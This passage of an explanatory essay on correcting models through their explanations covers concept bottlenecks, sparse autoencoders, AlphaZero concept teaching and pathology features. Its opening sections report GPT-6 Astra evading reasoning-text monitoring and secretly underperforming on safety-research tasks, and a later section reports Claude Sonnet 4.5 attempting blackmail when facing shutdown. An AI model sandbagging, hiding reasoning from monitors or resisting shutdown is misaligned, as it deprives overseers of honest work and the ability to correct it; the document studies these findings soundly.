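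By September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its reasoning text better and is less likely to include incriminating information. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in tests with reasoning texts of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed instructions about its own reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

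The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the reasoning text, some of the drop could be because Astra reveals less there.

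Keeping graders away from the text may not be enough to preserve it, because a model that doesn't need to write a step down can leave it out even if no one has penalised it for writing such steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two rough indicators: how well a model solves problems without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control the text when it does. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over the text, although the March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning sharply reduced it. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning, though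 they consider both indicators imperfect.

An OpenAI report from November 2026 shows that a reader of a model's text can miss important differences in its behavior. Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. They changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Astra completed 10% of the hidden scoring items on the safety tasks and 16% on the others, often without telling the user that it was doing less. GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference between the two kinds of task.

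The researchers then removed runs from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap of 6 points. Without open refusals, the gap was 5 points. Without the runs whose reasoning included an intention to hold back secretly, it was still 4.7. It shrank to 0.75 only when they also removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical concern. So the reasoning texts seldom included the decision to hold back, but most of them probably contained some sign of the reason for it. A supervisor would have been unlikely to see a brief ethical concern as important before the paired tasks showed that something was wrong. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation but can't rule out motives that don't appear in the text.

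### Keeping some evidence independent

The simplest precaution is to check a corrected model with an explanation method that was not used to correct it. On the clothing pictures, the LIME score did track the model's behaviour. The gradient penalty restored the accuracy and lowered the LIME score from 57.6 to 27.4, while HINT restored none of the accuracy and left the score at 51.4.

Agreement between methods is still weaker evidence than it seems, because related methods can fail together, as the three gradient-based ones did in Anders and colleagues' work. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes how researchers manipulated variants of LIME and of SHAP, another common method, to make unfair models look fairer.

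A separate method also stops being an independent check if the expert keeps retraining until the method gives the result she wants. Suppose LIME has a 10% chance of passing a network that still uses the shortcut. If she retrains up to 20 times and every attempt fails to remove the shortcut, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, if the errors are independent. A company that screens its models for monitorability before release could have the same problem, since it would tend to select the models that look monitorable.

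Leaving some cases out of the correction offers less protection, because the explanation maps that Anders and colleagues manipulated stayed manipulated on images the network had never seen. A whole type of explanation has to be kept free of training pressure. OpenAI's rule for graders is meant to ensure this for reasoning text.

Tests of behaviour don't rely on the model's explanation. The swapped loan application and the paired programming tasks both revealed something that an explanation had hidden or understated. But such tests work only if someone knows what to vary, and a language model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Exame describes a November study by OpenAI in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real programming work.

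Experts have to act on a model's explanation to correct the model through it, but doing so can make the explanation less reliable as evidence. How much less reliable depends on the method of correction. The gradient penalty puts the expert's verdict directly into a term that rewards a clean map. With counterexamples, the expert uses the map to find the problem, but the network then trains only on labelled examples, so it is not rewarded for a map that looks good. On the digits, the counterexamples still lowered all three wrong-reason scores. On the skin lesions, they did not improve accuracy and the scores hardly moved, but anyone who inspected the maps would still have seen the coloured patches. This visible failure is more useful than a clean map from a network that may not have changed.

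The same approach is possible with text. A supervisor who reads that a model plans to exploit a faulty test can fix the test without penalizing the model for the thought. OpenAI's guidelines similarly advise developers to clean up training data and avoid rewarding exploits.

This indirect route requires more from the expert than striking out part of a map. She has to understand the exploit to repair a test, and making a counterexample requires someone to decide what should replace the rejected part. A grey patch can be given a random shade, but to replace a texture in leaf tissue that nobody has named, she would first have to know what the leaf would look like without it.

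## Does feedback on concepts reach further than feedback on parts of the input?

An attribution map that highlights a red sports car doesn't show whether the colour mattered. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) shows the same problem with handwritten digits. In the training images each digit has its own colour, and in the test images the colours no longer match. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the map correctly highlighted the zero, but the network had relied on the zero's colour, which was that of the training nines, instead of its shape. An expert can't correct this with a mask, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

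If the explanation listed "colour" and "shape" separately, the expert could reject one and keep the other. That requires explanations made of concepts, which researchers either build into a model from the start or extract from an existing model.

### Correcting the value of a concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model in two. The first part, *g*, turns the input *x* into values for a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, *f*, calculates the answer from those values alone:

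*ĉ* = *g*(*x*),  *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

In one test, the input was a knee X-ray and the answer was a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. The ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The training data had to contain the right value of every concept as well as the right grade.

Here is an invented version with two concepts, in which *f* has learned the formula

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs.

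The model scores both concepts as 2, so it predicts a grade of 2.0. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The second part of the model then recalculates the grade as 1.2. She did not have to mark any pixels, and she can see that the spur score had added 0.8 to the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions with software that supplied the recorded concept values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, since the best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418 before any correction, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. But the knee is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to determine the grade, so the list leaves out little information about the grade that a model could use.

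An intervention also changes only one answer. The model's weights stay the same, so it may make the same mistake on the next X-ray. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past interventions so the model can reuse them on new cases.

### Ruling out a property everywhere

Stammer and colleagues went further and changed the model itself. Its first module converts a picture of simple objects into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. A second module predicts the picture's class from the table, and the explanation is a score for each entry. An expert can give feedback such as "never focus on the color to make your decision". Software translates the rule into a mask over the table, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues acts on the masked entries. Because these entries are properties of objects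 rather than pixels, one rule applies to every picture, wherever the objects are.

In their smaller dataset, pictures of the first class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in training but could have any colour in the test. A second class had a similar shortcut, based on material, and the third had none.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image network, no correction | 70.3% |
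| Image network, corrected maps | 70.8% |
| Concept model, no correction | 81.7% |
| Concept model, corrected concepts | 91.3% |

All four scored above 98% on held-out pictures that still contained the shortcuts. Correcting the maps hardly helped, because the grey cube was already the right object to look at. Feedback on location can sometimes help, though. On a larger dataset with seven classes, corrected maps raised the image network's accuracy by 4.8 points, and corrected concepts raised the concept model's by 4.0.

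The 91.3% figure relied on software that supplied the complete rule for each class, which an expert would rarely have. A separate experiment, in which the only feedback was that grey never counts, is closer to the case of an expert who knows only what cannot be the reason. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which Stammer and colleagues call a minor advantage. The classes have equally many test pictures, so average accuracy on the other two must have dropped from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied a lot between runs and the paper doesn't explain the drop, but a correct rule about one class seems to have reduced accuracy on the others.

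The rule about colour would have been worse if taken literally. Pictures of the third class contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, so a model that never used colour could not recognise them reliably. Feedback on concepts saves the expert a lot of work because it applies to every case at once, but this also means that a rule that is too broad does damage in every case.

### What a fixed list leaves out

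Both methods need people to name the concepts in advance. The biologist can't add a column for the odd patch of leaf tissue, because she doesn't know what distinguishes it. If the answer depends on something nobody named, a model that uses only the named concepts loses accuracy.

In Koh and colleagues' second task, predicting through concepts made the model less accurate. The model had to recognise 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the pictures wrong. When the two parts of the concept model were trained separately, with the second learning from true attribute values, the error was 24.0%. Training them together reduced it to 19.9%, but Koh and colleagues note that this may change the concepts to improve the answers.

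That freedom allows leakage, which means that a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than its true value does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it through mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage from the answer into a concept is present if

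*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*),

where *C* is the concept's true value, *Ĉ* the model's prediction of it and *Y* the answer. They distinguish this from leakage between concepts, where one predicted concept carries extra information about another.

Suppose the severity of arthritis also depends on a bone texture that radiologists have never named, and that the texture adds 0.2 to the grade. The model can't report the texture, but it can add 0.5 to its value for spurs whenever the texture is present, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For a patient with narrowing of 2, spurs of 2 and the texture, it reports spurs of 2.5 and predicts the right grade, 2.2. The radiologist, who doesn't know about the texture, corrects the value for spurs to 2. Her correction is accurate, but it also removes the texture's contribution, so the predicted grade drops to 2.0, which is wrong.

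Something like this may have happened in one of Koh and colleagues' knee models, trained with little emphasis on getting the concepts right. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased its error. Parisini and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, where a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts covers this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

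*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) measured leakage when a concept was missing. Each case had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was yes if at least two of them were yes. The model was given only two of the concepts. If those two agree, the answer is certain, and if they differ, it is equally likely to be yes or no. A model using only the true values of the two concepts would therefore have a 0.875 chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 because it had passed information about the third concept through its values for the other two.

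Leakage also occurred when the first part of the model was trained without the odd/even labels. It was trained only to predict whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, on images that contained neither. A second part then used these two confidence values to tell odd digits from even ones. The true concept values were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The confidence values reflect how much a digit resembles a four or a five, which differs from digit to digit.

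Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for the concept "young". Leakage can be measured, but a low score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model, training each once. One had almost no leakage (a score of 0.0017, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck), but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

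One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part. Parisini and colleagues consider such a model free of leakage by definition if its two parts are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, since they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about the data. Another remedy is to penalise surplus information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, with such penalties, accuracy rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts.

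These remedies make corrections safer, but the list of concepts is still incomplete. If the bone texture can no longer leak, the model can't use it. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a direct connection from the image to the answer for whatever the concepts miss, but they acknowledge that nobody could then change one concept cleanly, because the direct connection might be using it too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such connections as a form of leakage. So a fixed list of concepts either excludes what only the model has learned or includes it in a form that the expert can't see.

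### Features that the model found itself

A sparse autoencoder starts from the model's own activity instead of a human list. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activity inside a model, a long vector *h*, as a sum of recurring patterns:

*h* ≈ Σ_i *z_i* *d_i*.

Each direction *d_i* is a feature, and *z_i* measures how active the feature is. There may be many thousands of features, but training forces nearly all *z_i* to zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, whether or not people have a word for it.

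The features come without names. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), the standard procedure is to collect texts that activate a feature and have a language model describe what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active in new texts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models test each other's descriptions on up to 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.

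A label can pass this sort of test and still be far too broad. Suppose a label fits 90% of the excerpts that activate a feature and 10% of the others, and the feature is active in 1% of ordinary excerpts. Out of 10,000 ordinary excerpts, 100 activate the feature, and the label fits 90 of those. It also fits 990 of the remaining 9,900, so about 92% of the excerpts that match the label don't activate the feature.

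The difference matters most when someone has to decide whether to remove the feature. An automatic label might be "results of kidney tests" when the feature responds to one hospital's wording for those results. The results would be a sensible basis for a prediction, but the wording would be a shortcut. Random excerpts will rarely reveal the difference, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder excerpts, which activate a similar feature but not the one in question.

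Efforts to improve labels tend to favour features that are easy to describe. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to screen features and instructs it to be strict with vague labels such as "things" or "important words". *Steering LLMs?* (2026) matches features to the labels of an existing dataset and keeps the 50 best pairs. Such filtering is reasonable if the goal is reliable labels, but the dropped features are likely to include unfamiliar ones.

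For images, the biologist would get less help. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) states that computer vision has no labelling process equivalent to the one for language models, and its researchers themselves inspected the images that activated each feature. She could do the same with leaf discs. She may recognise something visible that the discs share, but if they share only a reflectance at 900 nanometres, which is infrared, she would not see what they have in common.

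### Training without an unwanted feature

Once someone has decided that a feature is unwanted, a model can be trained without it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the method deletes chosen concept directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the new task without them. People or models still have to choose the directions and identify what they represent.

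*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical text. A language model judges which features are relevant to the clinical task, and fine-tuning removes the contribution of those it considers irrelevant. If *A* is the set of rejected features, the rest of the model receives

*h*′ = *h* − Σ_{i∈*A*} *z_i* *d_i*.

Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in *h*′. This preserves clinical information that no feature represents, but it also preserves uncaptured shortcuts. One concept may also be spread over several features, a known fault called feature splitting, so a judge who rejects only one leaves the others in place. Even weak features can matter, because they may reflect how a particular institution writes its notes.

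Like an expert, the language model may reject a genuine sign of disease because it looks odd, and the software would then remove the sign without a doctor seeing it.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead selects features by their effects. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. It selects features that bring out the bad behaviour when strengthened and repair it when weakened, then penalises fine-tuning for pushing them in the harmful direction. Nobody has to understand a feature to know that it should be blocked, but the bad behaviour has to be recognisable. A shortcut and a discovery in leaf tissue both produce correct diagnoses on the laboratory images, so their effects there look the same.

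*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* also avoids labels, by finding the unwanted direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The method then blocks the new correlation but leaves the concept itself in the model, along with any useful signal from earlier training, so a mistaken removal should do less harm.

Removing a feature may have little effect even if the feature has a good label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores autoencoders separately on how readable their features are and how well those features control a model's output, and describes a gap between the two.

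### What a model can put into words

Another way around the labelling problem would be to look for representations inside the model that already correspond to words. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on such representations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's internal activity that makes it more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part that a few of these directions can express and a remainder.

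The expressible part accounted for 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers swapped the expressible part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength had this result in 5% of trials.

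The expressible part also mattered for reasoning that the model never wrote down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" internally before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representation, it answered 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the expressible parts changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the expressible part.

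This is encouraging for an expert who wants to correct a model's reasoning, because some of the intermediate steps are linked to words. But other processing did not depend on these word directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active word directions also barely affected many simple classification tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processes that adjust their posture.

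The study found that few autoencoder features align with the expressible part and that the rest mostly handle grammar and bookkeeping, so the inexpressible part may not be full of discoveries. But the method can only return words already in the model's vocabulary, mostly single words, so a concept without a name would show up as some related words or not at all. Recognising an odd patch of leaf tissue is also probably closer to simple classification than to a chain of reasoning. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the expressible part if it is sufficiently practised.

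Even a clearly labelled concept can be hard to judge. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled emails as an assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and had material it could use for blackmail. Words like "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model. An overseer could reasonably object to a model that behaves well because a scenario looks staged. When the researchers deleted 28 such words and word fragments from its internal activity, the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, but blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The labels were accurate and the deletion worked as intended, but the model's suspicion that it was being tested had been preventing some of the bad behaviour.

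With an autoencoder, the biologist could switch off an odd feature in every image at once. Unlike a mask, this would work even if the feature has no fixed place in the leaf and shares its pixels with real symptoms. She could also see which discs activate the feature, which a heat map of one disc wouldn't show. But she should switch it off only if it marks the plastic bags rather than the fungus, and a label like "slightly darker green tissue" would fit both.

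## Can experts learn what the model knows?

If the biologist could learn from the model what sets the odd patch of leaf tissue apart, she could judge the feature herself, and her corrections would carry information again. The best evidence that experts can learn this way comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint that a journal published in 2025, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught some of them to grandmasters.

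### Finding a concept that nobody has named

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. The search ends with one chosen line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, a vector *v*. To find it, they solved this problem:

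minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺_t ≥ *v* · *z*⁻_t for every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺_t is the network's activity at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*⁻_t is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present, so the constraints require the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, sets most entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best.

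A vector of zeros would satisfy all the constraints as written, so a solver needs another requirement, such as a difference of at least 1. In an invented example, two numbers describe the network's activity, and subtracting the rejected line's numbers from the chosen line's gives (2, 0) at the first step and (2, −1) at the second. The smallest vector that gives a difference of at least 1 at both steps is (0.5, 0), so the concept lies entirely in the first number. In a real network, a single pair of lines differs in many ways, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off at later steps. Each added line rules out more candidate vectors.

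They first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On positions not used for fitting, the constraints held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were present and 92% for strategic themes, but only 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses the concept rather than just containing it.

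To find difficult concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts twice, first keeping only those that another network could learn. This student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. This first filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

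The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted a set of basis vectors *u* from each. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

novelty = min_β ‖*v* − Σ_i β_i *u*_i^human‖² − min_γ ‖*v* − Σ_i γ_i *u*_i^AlphaZero‖².

β and γ are the weights that give the closest reconstruction. A concept passed if its score was positive for every number of basis vectors they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

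A positive score means only that the concept can be built better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, so the concept may still be present in human games. The score also can't measure what chess players know, because it uses the activity of AlphaZero's network for both sets of games. An idea that strong players understand but rarely get to play might therefore get a positive score.

Neither filter checks whether the concept is right, which matters more for oversight. A shortcut like the gel in the sugar beet study could pass as a teachable new concept, because another network could easily learn it from examples. This is less of a danger in chess, because AlphaZero learned by playing the same game in which people would use its ideas.

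### Four grandmasters

The filtered concepts had no names or descriptions, so Schut and colleagues turned them into puzzles for Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and in the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

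The study gives the scores as percentages without names. The counts in brackets are the ones that fit the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle.

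The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas. They called moves "clever", "something new" and "not natural". In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used it to provoke the pawn move that allows the queen sacrifice described earlier. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained in their own words what the pawn move weakened and how White could attack the pawn later. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

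The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first phase but rejected its move in a puzzle from the third. In the final phase, players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies even when they had learned the concept.

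The main text describes no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as often preferring a quiet move to winning material back. Schut and colleagues checked for this in the student networks by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The equivalent control for the grandmasters would have been a second group that studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions, though it is hard to recruit enough players of this strength for two groups.

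The conditions were also unusually good. The learners were among the best players in the world, so the new ideas were probably only a little beyond what they already knew. They could check a suggested line by playing it out on a board, and the program was reliably stronger than they were. AlphaZero's calculations accurately recorded its search, since nothing in its training rewarded it for misleading an observer. The biologist is also an expert, but she can't check a suggestion about a leaf disc by playing out moves, and her network may be an unreliable teacher because it may have learned about plastic bags.

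### A warning sign in fat tissue

Pathologists have learned a feature from a machine under less favourable conditions. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict from microscope slides how long patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer would survive. About 70% of the time, it gave a higher risk score to a patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who did not. Known features, such as how deep the tumour had grown, accounted for only 18% of the variation in its risk scores.

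To find out what else the network used, Wulczyn and colleagues had a second model sort small image patches into 200 groups by visual similarity. Together, the groups accounted for 73 to 80% of the variation in the network's risk scores. Three pathologists then described the ten most informative groups. The group with by far the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature.

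Another of the ten groups, linked to low risk, consisted of "out of focus regions" with mostly low-grade tumour. The low-grade tumour could explain the low risk, but the network may also have learned something about blur. So the same procedure produced both a promising new sign and a possible shortcut, and the pathologists could tell them apart only because they already knew what an unfocused slide looks like.

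The tumour adipose feature was easy to learn. Wulczyn and colleagues asked five people whether it was present in each of 200 patches. The two pathologists agreed with the machine's grouping on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the three people without pathology training agreed on 90.0% to 95.5%.

Recognising a patch is easier than judging a patient's whole set of slides. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the harder task at a hospital in Monza, Italy, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023). Two pathologists studied example images and practised on archived cases. They then used ordinary microscopes to rate the feature in 258 cases as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They did not know the patients' outcomes.

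They gave the same rating in 72% of cases, and agreed in 90% on whether the feature was widespread. Since most cases were not widespread, chance alone would have produced agreement in about two thirds of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. L'Imperio and colleagues cite scores of 0.23 to 0.28 for an established warning sign, tumour invasion of lymph or blood vessels, on the same kind of stained slide.

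The ratings also predicted survival. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). For deaths from the cancer, the ratio was 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70). Patients with the feature in only one or a few places had no higher death rate. The main planned comparison, which counted "several places" as present, gave a ratio of 1.55 for all deaths (1.07 to 2.25) and an inconclusive 1.86 for deaths from the cancer (0.95 to 3.62). These results come from two readers at one hospital, but survival provides a check that the chess study lacked, because it did not depend on what the network or the pathologists believed.

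Pathologists might have found the feature without a machine. While the network's feature was still new, another group described tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells at the tumour's edge, a sign they called SARIFA. According to *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, they had noticed it during routine diagnosis. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They found direct contact in 117 of the 175 patches they examined with the machine's feature, including all 25 of the most typical ones, and in none of the 125 patches without it.

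In most of the mismatched patches, a strip of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. Some showed inflammation or nerve tissue that only looked like tumour. Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 cancers without direct contact, and about a third had the machine's feature. Patients with the feature did not do significantly worse than those without it. This suggests that contact matters, rather than closeness alone, though with so few cases the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

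An expert who has learned what the model knows could make this sort of correction. She could tell the network to count fat only where tumour cells touch it and to ignore nerve tissue that resembles tumour. But the two pathologists in Monza had learned the machine's version of the concept, and their lessons gave them no reason to distinguish tumour cells touching fat from tumour cells near it. That distinction came from people who had developed a similar concept on their own.

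### Models that teach by talking

AlphaZero could only show its calculations, but a language model can also answer questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability to teach people what a model knows. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a conversation that helps a person understand how it works. As they talk, the model works out what the person knows and has misunderstood, and adapts its explanations accordingly.

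Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chess tutor. The tutor detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It introduces a concept with an invented name, "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answers questions about them. Schut and colleagues had similarly suggested letting players in their own study try their preferred move and see how AlphaZero replied. A grandmaster could then have learned why a rejected move was worse, which a printed line of play doesn't always show.

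The invented name draws on 2025 work by Hewitt and colleagues. Their method, as Kim and colleagues describe it, adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that no existing word quite fits. For example, "machine good" could stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good". People can then use the word when they talk to the model and ask about it.

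A word like this would let experts refer to an unnamed feature when they correct the model. With a word for the odd leaf texture, the biologist could at least ask the model to diagnose a disc without relying on that texture. But she would still have to learn the word's meaning from examples, and she might mistake it for a similar one. Pathologists who learned "tumour adipose feature" from pictures could easily have taken it to mean contact with fat, since the most typical pictures all showed contact.

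Kim and colleagues say their approach relies on a cooperative model. A conversation can leave out important behaviour, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think inspecting the model's internals is better. They also suggest combining the two methods, with researchers altering a model's internal activity while asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. Kim and colleagues report no experiment testing this idea.

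They also wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use this period to catch up. Newer evidence shows that GPT-6 Astra did less work on tasks that resembled safety research and often did not tell the user, which is a reason not to take a model's cooperation for granted. If a model held back while teaching an expert, it would be hard for the expert to notice, because the expert doesn't know everything the model could teach.

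### Explanations that did not teach

Even a cooperative model may teach poorly. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people a strategy for finding faults in circuits. The best test splits the possible fault locations into two equal groups. With eight locations, splitting them four and four yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can give, while splitting them one and seven yields only 0.54 bits on average.

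A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models translated the rules into plain English. Three language models, including two that had written explanations, then rated the results. They preferred these explanations to the hand-written templates of earlier studies. Ai and colleagues checked the best-rated texts themselves before using any. For one task, some highly rated texts made the critical error of ignoring the structure of the circuit. The researchers could spot this because they already knew the strategy, but a student probably could not have.

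The researchers analysed the results of 144 people recruited online. Forty learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by human experts. Everyone then chose tests in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would yield.

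The three groups did not differ significantly on any type of problem (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). When Ai and colleagues looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with practice alone. The models' explanations made no significant difference there (*p* = 0.75). This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Ai and colleagues think the models' texts were too long for the task, while the experts stuck to the central rule.

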